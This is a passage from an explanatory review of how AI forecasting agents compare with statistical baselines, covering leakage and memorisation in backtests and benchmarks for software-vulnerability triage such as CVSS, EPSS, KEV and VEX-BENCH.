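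Unlike a formula, an agent can give the same flaw a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.5 on the next. Averaging the Brier scores of several runs estimates how well a single run will do. Averaging the probabilities before scoring them improves the score by exactly the variance between the runs. If attackers exploit the flaw, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have an average score of 0.13, while their average, 0.7, scores 0.09. Averaging the probabilities is legitimate, but it takes two runs per forecast here, and the evaluator should say so. Ten runs on each of 40 exploited flaws still cover only 40 flaws, so a bootstrap should keep all the runs on one flaw together.

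Counting only an agent's best run is misleading, because someone has to know the answer to pick it. Huang found that agents scored 18 to 20 percentage points higher on customer-service tasks when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when they had a single attempt. Huang also compared the ten top-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs, giving equal weight to each code repository. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the interval for the difference included zero or the gap was under two points. After widening the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, Huang could not distinguish the entries in any pair. Forecasting leaderboards with hundreds of entries need a similar correction.

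## Leakage and memorisation in the comparison

Most comparisons between agents and simple baselines use events that are already over, because waiting for new ones takes months. The evaluator asks for a forecast as of some earlier date and scores it immediately. This works only if neither the agent nor the baseline has information from after that date, either in its inputs or in the model itself. The presence of such information is called leakage.

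A small amount of leakage can change which method scores better. Suppose that without leakage an agent's Brier score would be 0.20, worse than a regression's 0.18. If the agent has memorised the outcomes of one case in five and predicts those with certainty, its score falls to 0.16. Memorising one case in ten is enough for a tie. A larger test set doesn't help, because the number of leaked cases grows with it.

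### How later information gets in

A language model's training data may contain the outcome that the agent is asked to predict. For example, a model trained on text up to June 2026 may have learned from news reports that attackers exploited a particular flaw in 2025. A base rate or a regression doesn't use such reports, so this kind of leakage favours the agent.

Leakage also distorts comparisons between language models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, without search, about questions from the prediction market Manifold. Eleven had training cutoffs late enough to cover some of the outcomes, and all eleven were more accurate on those questions than on later ones. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of 27 earlier questions and 51% of 181 later ones. Douven also averaged the forecasts of ten large commercial models and, separately, those of five small models that run on a personal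 computer and had earlier cutoffs. The small models' Brier score was 36% higher (worse) on the original 208 questions, but only 9% higher on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Harder questions probably don't explain why the large models' score rose from 0.254 on the first set to 0.312 on the second, because the small models scored about the same on both (0.345 and 0.340).

An agent with a search tool can also find the answer on a page written after the event. Simple baselines rarely search, so this favours the agent too.

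Finally, a feature may have been recorded after the decision date. A patient's chart might list a drug that doctors gave because the patient had already deteriorated. Both sides can gain from such a feature, but the baseline often gains more. A regression learns from thousands of past cases how the drug is associated with deterioration, while an agent that reads one chart at a time may overlook it. Market prices can leak information in the same way. The closing prices in Douven's data had a Brier score of 0.098, but they reflected news that came out long after the models' cutoffs. Prices from August 2025, the latest cutoff of any model, scored 0.132. The 15 models averaged 0.266, which is about twice the August score but 2.7 times the closing score, so using closing prices would have exaggerated the market's advantage.

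The date of the outcome can be wrong as well. Attackers may use a flaw for weeks before CISA adds it to KEV, so an agent that "predicts" the listing may only be reading reports of attacks already under way.

### A date rule for software flaws

Alpay and Alpay designed their triage study, published in June 2026, to keep later evidence out. Each flaw has a decision time, which is its publication date plus a fixed window. The method may use only documents dated up to that time, and it can't use undated ones. It trains on flaws from earlier years and ranks 12,012 later ones. The main measure is recall of future exploited flaws in the top 50.

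The method uses a retrieval model and a logistic regression rather than an agent. The retrieval model finds documents whose text resembles the flaw's description, and the regression calculates a probability from the flaw's severity, its type of weakness and statistics about those documents.

To measure the leak, Alpay and Alpay dropped the rule, splitting the flaws between training and test at random and admitting documents of any date. Recall rose from 0.005 to 0.044, an 8.5-fold increase on the unrounded figures. The random split lets the regression learn from flaws published after the ones it is ranking, and the unfiltered documents may describe the attacks themselves. Because the experiment changed both at once, it can't show which mattered more.

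The direction of this result is believable, but the size is very uncertain. The paper does not give the number of flaws exploited after their decision time, but its recalls of 0.005, 0.010, 0.016 and 0.026 fit 1, 2, 3 and 5 hits out of about 192 flaws (or twice as many hits out of about 384). The 8.5-fold increase is therefore relative to one or two hits. If there was only one hit, a second would have halved the increase. Choosing fifty flaws at random would have caught about 0.4% of the total, so a recall of 0.005 is close to chance.

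The paper also reports a recall of 0.026 for its method under the date rule, without explaining why this differs from the 0.005. Relative to 0.026, the leak inflates recall only 1.7-fold. Ranking by severity alone achieved a recall of 0.010, so the method's advantage over that baseline is either about three flaws or about six.

Adding EPSS as a feature raised recall to 0.068, about 13 hits. Alpay and Alpay consider EPSS almost a label and leave it out by default. An EPSS score from the decision date is a fair baseline, and probably the strongest one, but a score from after the first attacks leaks the outcome.

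### Will a cancer trial finish?

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested more capable models and checked for leakage more thoroughly. Four language models estimated the chance that each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials (large, late-stage tests of a treatment) would be completed rather than stopped early. About 75% of the trials were completed. The models were not agents, because they answered from a single prompt without searching. Leakage could therefore come only from their training data or from the trial records in the prompt.

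On the full records, three of the four models clearly beat the base rate, which Fezzi took from older trials. Claude Opus 5.5's error was 48% lower than the base rate's, and the errors of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were each about a third lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than the base rate, mostly because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.

| Forecaster | Brier, full record | Brier, enrolment withheld | ROC area, enrolment withheld | ROC area, 136 newer trials |
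|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boosted trees | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.556 | 0.566 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.258 | 0.716 | 0.574 |

The enrolment field in the records revealed part of the answer. For a stopped trial, it shows how many patients had joined before the trial stopped, even though it looks like part of the trial's design. The typical completed trial enrolled 102% of its planned number, and the typical stopped trial 47%. The planned number alone had no predictive value. When Fezzi removed enrolment, the boosted trees lost their whole advantage over the base rate, while the three better models kept most of theirs (41%, 26% and 22% of the base rate's error). The leak had therefore mainly improved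 the baseline's score, and a somewhat weaker language model could have lost to the trees solely because of it.

Memorisation was harder to rule out. Fezzi gave the models each trial's design, without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised it. Every model claimed to recognise at least 89% of the trials, so the yes-or-no answers were uninformative. But the models also returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which they could not have done by guessing. When the prompt contained only the registry number and title, the models ranked the trials almost as well as they did from the full design without enrolment. The rest of the design therefore added little once a model could identify the trial.

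The cleanest test uses 136 other trials whose status became final on or after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. All four models ranked these much less accurately. Claude kept a little over half of its advantage over chance and GPT-5.5 a little under half, while the results for Gemini and DeepSeek were consistent with guessing. Claude's lead over the boosted trees was large, but its interval just included zero. Fezzi reports only the ROC area for these trials, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in Brier score remains.

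Lost memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer trials could be harder to predict. Fezzi tested the role of memory by comparing models with different cutoffs. Claude's cutoff was in June 2026, so only Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 trials that became final between December and June. If memory explained its lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been largest on those trials. It was 0.01 there and 0.24 on the 43 trials that neither model could have seen. This is evidence against memory as the source of Claude's lead, although only nine of those 43 trials had stopped early.

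A more common check, which compares scores by the year in which results appeared, would have wrongly cleared the models of memorisation. The boosted trees serve as the control because they can't remember anything. When the 675 trials are sorted this way, the trees' ROC area falls from 0.789 in the oldest group to 0.550 in the newest, while Claude's falls only from 0.949 to 0.887. Almost all the trials in the newest group had also ended before Claude's cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of them. The trees declined because the stopped trials in that group had run for longer and enrolled more patients, so low enrolment was no longer a sign that a trial had stopped. An evaluator who didn't know this could conclude that newer trials are harder for everyone and that Claude handles them well.

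### Old and new datasets

Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested a multi-agent system that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in four roles. One agent analysed the columns of a table, another proposed new features, a third retrieved similar past cases and the last made the prediction. The baselines were three automated machine-learning (AutoML) programs, which try many standard models and combine the best without using a language model. They are more elaborate than a regression but still need little computing power. Five of the datasets were famous ones from before GPT-4o's cutoff, and the researchers describe the other six as released after it. The table gives the best ROC area for the agent system and for the baselines.

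| Dataset | Agents | AutoML |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the cutoff* | | |
| Heart disease | 0.944 | 0.915 |
| Titanic survival | 0.840 | 0.854 |
| Breast cancer | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Diabetes | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| Adult income | 0.985 | 0.910 |
| *After the cutoff* | | |
| Student depression | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.809 | 0.998 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.912 | 0.946 |
| Students' AI tools | 0.505 | 0.508 |
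| Rental prices | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Intensive care admission | 0.731 | 0.915 |

The agents led on three of the five old datasets. AutoML led on five of the six new ones, and neither did better than chance on the sixth. Sanatizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to memorisation, which is plausible. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4 reproduced classic datasets word for word.

The two groups differ in more than age, however. The old datasets cover different subjects from the new ones, and a few results depend on small test sets (77 patients for intensive care). The split by date is also doubtful, because the paper's references date the two depression datasets to 2023, before the cutoff. The strongest evidence comes from the three private datasets, which GPT-4o is least likely to have seen. AutoML led by 0.03 on employees, 0.005 on rents and 0.18 on intensive care. That supports the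 claim that AutoML was better on unfamiliar tables, though its lead on rents was tiny. It is weak evidence about newer models, and Fezzi's results suggest that the order can be different with a 2026 model and a task where background knowledge helps.

*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, workshop at the NDSS security conference, February 2026) found that models did slightly better on cases from after their cutoffs, the opposite of what we would expect if memory always helped. The study tested three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) on 384 software flaws, half from before the cutoffs and half from after. The models answered four questions about each flaw, such as whether attackers were exploiting it and whether they could automate the attack. The average F1 score was 0.393 for the older flaws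 and 0.437 for the newer ones.

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the training data contained outdated or conflicting reports about the older flaws. Memory can mislead in this way, since a flaw that was harmless on publication may be under attack a year later. But the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075), and even that result comes from a test that treats 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, although they all used the same flaws. F1 also changes with the mix of correct answers, which may differ between the two halves. For 20 of the flaws, the prompt included the KEV entry, which shows that attackers have exploited the flaw. The study had no statistical baseline, so it can't show whether the models would beat a rule that always gives the most common answer.

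### Defences and their gaps

The safest defence is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. No page or training set can contain the outcome, and the evaluator can save the baseline's forecast on the same day as the agent's. The main drawback is the wait, since a convincing comparison with a market needs hundreds of resolved questions and the model may change before they resolve. Fezzi ran the same prompts twice, about a week apart, and found that Google had replaced the model with a newer one under the same name. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.815 to 0.868 between the two runs.

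An easier alternative is to use past events from after the model's cutoff and turn search off. This depends on the published cutoff, which can be vague. The documentation for Gemini 3.6 Flash gives March 2026 but says that the model's knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025. It also depends on dating outcomes correctly. Of Fezzi's 136 newer trials, 27 had collected their main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been known long before the registry recorded them.

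Many agents need search, and evaluators often restrict it to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this restriction on about 390 resolved questions. With Google's date filter, 71% of the questions returned at least one page containing major information from after the forecast date, and 41% returned a page that directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter was worse, at 81% and 55%. A model that read leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With pages that leaked strongly or gave the answer, it scored 0.10.

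Some pages leak later information because their owners updated them after the original date, others because a sidebar links to newer stories, and others because the date is wrong. The subtlest leaks come from what a page omits. For example, if a page lists every resignation up to today and a minister isn't on it, the minister presumably stayed.

An evaluator can instead have a person or another model read each retrieved page and discard those with later information. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a forecasting agent, combines four layers of defence in its search. Such audits catch updated articles more easily than missing information that hints at the outcome, and they can't correct the order of the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search for pages from 2022 still uses today's search engine. Suppose an obscure bank failed in 2023.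 A search today might put a 2022 blog post doubting its finances at the top, although almost nobody read it at the time. The post was written before the failure, but its ranking was produced afterwards and can hint at what happened. Searching a frozen copy of the web would exclude later edits, and using a ranking method from the same period would remove most of this bias, but neither affects what the model remembers from training.

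Evaluators can hide names and dates to stop models from relying on memory. This seems to work for share prices. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten models tried to identify disguised stocks, and the best model's five guesses included the right stock only 10.2% of the time, close to chance. Hiding names and dates failed for Fezzi's cancer trials, where models could identify many trials from their design alone.

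*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) writes the contaminated part of a forecast as $\gamma L_t \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $L_t$ is how strongly the model has memorised a company in a given period, $\gamma$ is how much that memory affects the forecast, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the later surprise. The paper concludes that hiding names is ineffective, because leakage continues as long as $\gamma$ and $L_t$ are both above zero. That seems too strong as a general rule, since little of the memory can reach the forecast if disguising a stock makes it nearly unrecognisable. But an evaluator has to measure recognition after hiding the names, as Fezzi did, rather than assume it is gone.

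Hiding names also removes legitimate information. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) notes that the names and dates that trigger a model's memory are probably also what a financial analyst needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models predicted credit downgrades much better from the original company texts than from anonymised ones, and that memory of later events did not explain the difference. Anonymising had removed informative numbers and names, and changed how the models interpreted the rest. An agent that does worse than a regression after anonymisation may therefore be missing its memory of the outcomes, or evidence it would have in real use.

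## Vulnerability triage

Vulnerability triage means deciding which software flaws to deal with first. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, counted 16,255 new entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in the first three months of 2026, or about 180 a day. Each patch takes staff time and can break a working system, so no organisation applies them all at once. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* cites a survey of more than 600 security professionals in which 67% felt they had no time to deal with every flaw.

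Triage depends on four separate questions: how much harm an attack could do, whether attackers will try it, whether a flaw in a shared component affects the product that uses it, and whether a line of code flagged by a scanner is actually flawed. Only the question about attackers has a strong statistical baseline, because EPSS is trained on years of recorded attacks. Severity has a decent one, since the words in a flaw's description predict its official score fairly well. Agents get their best results on the other two questions, where the ready-made baselines are scanners and giving the same answer every time.

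### How severe is the flaw?

The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its most widely used version, an analyst fills in eight components. Four concern the attack: whether it works over a network, how complicated it is, what access rights it needs, and whether a user must act first. One records whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, and three rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, with labels from "low" to "critical" (9.0 and above). The score describes how bad an attack would be but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

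Severity is the most studied of these questions, with 9 of the 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*. Automating severity scoring has also become more useful. Until April 2026, analysts at NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, scored nearly every flaw. They now score only flaws that are in KEV or that affect federal or critical software.

In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) tested how well a flaw's short text description predicts its official CVSS and CWE labels. They trained the models on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 36,325 from 2024. The simple baselines used only word counts, weighted so that rare words matter more. The language model was Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from 2024.

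| Method | Severity label correct | All eight components correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "medium" | about 49% | not given |
| Phi-3.5, prompted only (2,000 flaws) | 20.8% | 2.4% |
| Random forest on word counts | 66.9% | 41.8% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 67.1% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5, fine-tuned | 69.9% | 48.8% |

The paper doesn't give the first row, but its accuracy and recall figures imply that about 49% of the test flaws were "medium", so the prompted model did much worse than always answering "medium". Part of the problem was arithmetic, because the model's stated scores rarely matched its own components. When Dixit and colleagues applied the official formula to those components, the model's accuracy rose to 43.5%, still below the constant answer. A large model from 2026 would probably do far better, but the study didn't include one.

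Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, took two and a half hours on a laptop chip and put the language model 2.8 percentage points ahead of logistic regression. The lead is real, since the paired interval excludes zero, but it amounts to only about 1,000 of the 36,325 flaws. The two methods also made different mistakes. At least one was right on 75.8% of the flaws, so a system that chose between their answers could score no higher than that, and any real one would score lower because it would sometimes choose the wrong answer.

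The regression caught 50.7% of the critical flaws when the researchers used it to predict the label directly, and 73.3% when they used it to predict the eight components and then applied the formula. The second method had the same overall accuracy but raised more false alarms. Comparing a new agent with only the direct version would have overstated the agent's advantage on critical flaws.

### Will attackers exploit it?

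KEV lists a flaw only after there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and only if the flaw has an official identifier and a clear remedy. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 639 days between publication and listing among the entries studied, so a team that waited for KEV would patch many flaws too late.

EPSS instead forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores daily. The model uses more than 1,000 signals, including the flaw's description, vendor, age and CVSS components, as well as exploit code and online mentions. The third version, from 2023, fed these signals into gradient-boosted trees trained on records of attacks. A calibration step turns the model's output into a probability.

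Daily updates matter because the evidence changes. CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025, had an EPSS score of 0.035 after a week, which already put it among the top 5% of flaws of the same age. Its score was 0.638 after 30 days, and CISA added it to KEV on 11 March 2026.

Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which trains and maintains the model, says in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it improved the ranking method, the calibration and the program that recognises exploit code. On data from 4 May, the old version scored 0.514 and the new one 0.633, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The measure seems to be average precision. If so, about 2.5% of the 318,000 flaws that EPSS covers, or roughly 8,000, were exploited. The improvement is large, but the company measured it itself, and the announcement gives no figure for the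 improved calibration.

### Language models against EPSS

The most direct comparison also comes from the maintainer. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* tested the language models GPT-4o mini (2024), Claude 3.7 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 (2025). The models estimated the chance that attackers would exploit each of 50,000 flaws within 30 days. The table gives the approximate share of exploited flaws that each method would catch if a team could fix 10% of all flaws.

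| Method | Coverage at 10% effort |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35% |
| EPSS | 80% |
| Empirical Security's commercial model | 95% |

The language models did better than chance but far worse than a baseline that is free to download. Their probabilities clustered on a few values, so many flaws were tied. Their precision also dropped sharply once they had found about 15% of the exploited flaws. Empirical Security suggests this is where public reports of known attacks ran out, which would mean the models were mostly recognising past exploitation.

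This result may not apply to agents in general. The company maintains EPSS and sells the model in the last row, so it had an interest in the result, though it published the code and the scores. EPSS also had more data to work with. The program fetched each flaw's public record and put it in the prompt, while EPSS also used exploit code, online mentions and attack data. The company calls its program an agent, but the language model did not choose what to look up. An agent that searched for exploit code might do much better. The company also stratified the sample by EPSS score, which would have made the ranking easier for EPSS if it gave extra weight to very high and very low scores.

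The cost comparison overstates what a team would need to spend. Scoring 50,000 flaws with three models cost $2,400, or 1.6 cents per estimate. The company's extrapolation to $288,000 a day assumes that a team would run all three models on 250,000 flaws every hour. Running one model once a day, as often as EPSS updates, would cost about $4,000 a day. A team could spend less by scoring only flaws in software it uses, but the cost would still be high for forecasts that are worse than EPSS's.

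The models in this test are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with 2026 models. The gap of 45 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 and EPSS is large enough that a better model alone might not close it, particularly if it still lacked the attack data. But the test is worth repeating, because 2026 models beat boosted trees in Fezzi's results on cancer trials.

### Two positive claims

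*POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a language model through separating the threats in a report, scoring their severity, forecasting exploitation and recommending fixes. The system clearly helped the underlying models. GPT-5's score for ranking threats correctly, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.602 to 0.873.

The baselines were other language models, including the same models without the added stages. The researchers graded the exploitation forecasts by how closely they matched EPSS scores, so a perfect result would reproduce EPSS, and no result could show an improvement on it. A simple baseline would repeat the latest EPSS score. For flaws with a stable trend, the best version of POLAR had a typical error of 0.00016, but repeating the last score might do as well when scores hardly change. Sudden changes are more informative, and there the best version's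 error was 0.060, compared with 0.102 for the same model without POLAR. A year later, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) revised the system in *Polar* and added Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the baselines they list are again language models.

ThreatLens has better baselines, although it isn't an agent. Each week, it ranks flaws that aren't yet in KEV by their chance of being added within 30 days, using only evidence available by that week. Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues trained it on earlier flaws and tested it on later ones. They compared several ways of scoring the same evidence, including a neural network built on a small language model.

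| Method | Future KEV entries in the weekly top 20 |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule combining the signals | 19.0% |
| CVSS | 19.3% |
| EPSS | 24.7% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 61.7% |
| Neural text ranker | 75.6% |
| Logistic regression on structured features | 80.0% |

The best method is a logistic regression whose features include counts of security advisories and published exploits, the flaw's age, and its EPSS and CVSS scores. Removing EPSS from the features lowers the result only to 77.3%. Beating EPSS on this task would therefore be weak evidence of an agent's ability, because a regression on public data also beats EPSS by a wide margin.

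The "top 20" is drawn from a shortened list of flaws. The researchers kept every future KEV entry but only about 50 other flaws for each of them, so a typical week's list had 510 flaws instead of roughly 300,000. On such a list, catching 8 of 10 future entries leaves 12 false alarms in the top 20. Each false alarm represents about 600 flaws in the full catalogue, so a real team would have to work through about 7,000 flaws to catch the same 8 entries. The comparison between methods is still fair in this respect, because they all ranked the same lists.

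The size of the lead over EPSS is less certain. The regression was trained to predict KEV listings, while EPSS predicts attacks of any kind, including many that never lead to a listing. The forward-in-time test also covers only 92 KEV flaws. The regression put 90 of them in a weekly top 50 before they were listed, and EPSS did so for 25. In a broader test on 1,264 flaws, which was not strictly chronological, the shares were 55.5% for the regression and 30.1% for EPSS.

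### The case against EPSS

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that fewer than 20% of the KEV entries it studied had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS before CISA listed them, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. By contrast, their CVSS scores tended to be high.

The figure is a fair warning to anyone who patches only flaws scored above 0.5, but it doesn't show that EPSS is badly calibrated or ranks flaws badly. If 1,000 flaws each have a true risk of 5%, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, and a perfect forecaster would have scored every one at 0.05. When few flaws are exploited, most of the exploited ones will have had low probabilities unless the early evidence is very clear. The study also took the highest of several monthly scores, so it could have missed a rise shortly before a flaw was listed. High CVSS scores, meanwhile, are common. Empirical Security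 points out that fixing everything rated 7.0 or above can mean fixing more than half of all published flaws.

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a fairer test by selecting the same number of flaws with each score. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already in KEV. A selected flaw counted as a success if CISA added it to KEV in the following 180 days.

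| Flaws published | Budget | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Later KEV entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1% | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| | 5% | 5 | 16 | 40 |
| | 10% | 9 | 20 | 40 |
| January to March 2026 | 1% | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| | 5% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| | 10% | 5 | 3 | 11 |

At the 5% budget, random choice would catch about 2 of the 40 flaws in 2025. EPSS caught 16, about eight times as many, but missed the other 24. For early 2026, CVSS was ahead by one flaw, which is not a statistically meaningful difference.

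CVSS's lead over EPSS in early 2026 depended on how the researchers broke ties. CVSS gives thousands of flaws the same score of 9.8. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws had that score, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were open to them. The researchers chose the earliest published, but another rule could have caught anywhere from 3 to 9 of the KEV entries. EPSS was ahead across that whole range. For early 2026 the range was 1 to 5, so a different rule could have put EPSS ahead. An agent that gives hundreds of flaws the same 90% chance of exploitation also creates ties, and an evaluator should report the range for it too.

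CVSS could still add something to EPSS, since the two lists had little in common, but in 2025 a team would have done about as well by going further down the EPSS list. The two 5% lists for that year together contained 3,570 flaws, including 19 KEV entries, while the EPSS list at a 10% budget contained 3,837 flaws, including 20 KEV entries. In early 2026, using CVSS as well as EPSS would have caught two more flaws than EPSS alone at either budget, but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

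The more serious worry is that EPSS learns from past attacks, and AI may change how attackers choose their targets. *FORGE* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that automatically exploits published flaws for about $1.50 each. It succeeded about as often on flaws with low EPSS scores as on those with high scores. EPSS works because human attackers concentrate on a small share of the flaws they could use, and that pattern could weaken if automation makes the rest worth using. EPSS's probabilities would become too low first, as more flaws came under attack. Its ranking would get worse only if attackers also began to prefer different flaws.

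There is no direct test of this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Version 4 of EPSS, which dates from March 2025, still scored about 20 times the chance level on the maintainer's measure in May 2026. But that measure covers all published flaws, including old ones that attackers have used for years, so it could stay high while forecasts for new flaws got worse. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures for new flaws, the share that version 4 caught fell from 40% in 2025 to 27% in early 2026. The 2026 group has only 11 cases, though, and a result at least that low would occur about 30% of the time even if nothing had changed. Both groups of flaws also predate version 5. EPSS takes in new exploit code every day and its maintainers retrain it from time to time, which should limit any loss of accuracy, but it can't learn a new pattern of attack until that pattern appears in the data.

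### From scores to actions

CVSS and EPSS produce scores, which a team must still turn into decisions. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers four questions: whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much harm it would do to the organisation's work and to the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions: "Track", "Track*" (watch more closely), "Attend" (fix sooner than usual) or "Act" (fix immediately).

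*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on the four questions for 384 flaws, using twelve styles of prompt. The models were cheap ones from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. CISA's published answers served as the answer key for three of the questions. The answer to the fourth depends on the organisation, so the researchers invented three organisations, including a power plant and a leisure centre.

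All four models overstated the urgency. Three gave too urgent an instruction more often than the right one, and only Gemini was right most of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the power-plant scenario, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. DeepSeek did better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

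The study has no constant-answer baseline, but its results suggest how well one would do. "Track" was by far the most common correct instruction. If it made up more than half of the answers, always saying "Track" would have been right more often than three of the four models. This baseline's kappa would be 0, slightly below theirs, and it would never warn anyone about an attack under way. Overstating urgency is also a problem, because marking most flaws as urgent doesn't help a team decide which to fix first.

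### Is this product affected?

A vulnerability's EPSS score is the same for every organisation. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* discusses advice from Anthropic's security team to patch everything in KEV first, then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. Empirical Security agrees, but points out that EPSS doesn't account for which software an organisation runs, what an attacker can reach or which protections are in place. The company sells products that try to fill this gap, but the gap is real. For example, a program may include a library with a dangerous flaw but never call the flawed function.

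*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component affects the project that uses it. Each of the 75 cases pairs a real project, typically with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, with a flaw in one of its components. The agent gets the code and the flaw's identifier, and can search the web. Experts wrote the answers by hand, and the researchers removed the projects' version history so that agents couldn't find later fixes there.

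The project was not affected in 53 of the 75 cases, so always answering "not affected" is right 70.7% of the time. The table compares this baseline with two common scanners and three of the nine agents. The scanners mostly match component names and versions against lists of known flaws.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of affected projects found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not affected" | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
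| Always "affected" | 29.3% | 100% | 45.4% |
| OSV-Scanner | 33.3% | 77.3% | 40.5% |
| Trivy | 38.7% | 59.1% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 54.6% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 79.9% |

The scanners are weak opponents. Both have a lower F1 score than a rule that calls every project affected. Had the paper compared agents only with scanners, even MiniMax would have looked like a large advance, although its accuracy is level with the constant answer. (It ran out of time on 12% of its attempts, which counted as errors.)

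The best agents, which are 2026 models, beat every baseline in the table. GPT-5.5 made about 8 errors per run, compared with 22 for the constant answer. It correctly flagged about 16 affected projects and wrongly flagged about 2 others, which would almost never happen by chance. The result fits the earlier argument about noise, since whether a project is affected depends mostly on code that the agents can read.

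Whether to rely on the agent depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a needless patch. Claude Opus 4.6 found about 19 of the 22 affected projects and raised about 6 false alarms. Patching everything would cover all 22 but require 53 needless patches. On these figures, a team does better with Claude as long as one missed flaw does less harm than about 18 needless patches. A missed flaw in a bank's public website might well do more harm than that, in which case patching everything is better. GPT-5.5 has higher accuracy than Claude but misses 6 affected projects, so it is the better choice only for a team that minds false alarms almost as much as misses.

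The benchmark is small, and its cases come from popular open-source projects whose developers had proposed updating the component. The share of affected projects could be quite different in a company's private code, which would change the constant answer's accuracy. The task isn't easy for experts either. When five of them independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement beyond chance was 0.667, where 1 is perfect.

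### Is the alert real?

Other scanners look for new flaws in a company's own code and raise many false alarms. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave agents alerts from such scanners and asked which were false. They ran three language models from 2025 in three agent programs, and also prompted each model directly with the flagged file.

One test used 50 alerts from real Java projects, of which 31 were false. Calling every alert false is therefore right 62% of the time. It also gets an F1 score of 76.5%, because the study counts false alarms as the class to find. Six of the twelve combinations of model and program scored lower than that. Neither figure is much use for choosing a system, as the counts make clear. (Some totals are below 50, apparently because a few runs gave no usable answer.)

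| Method | Accuracy | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false alarm" | 62.0% | 31 of 31 | 19 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 62.0% | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 77.6% | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 70.8% | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

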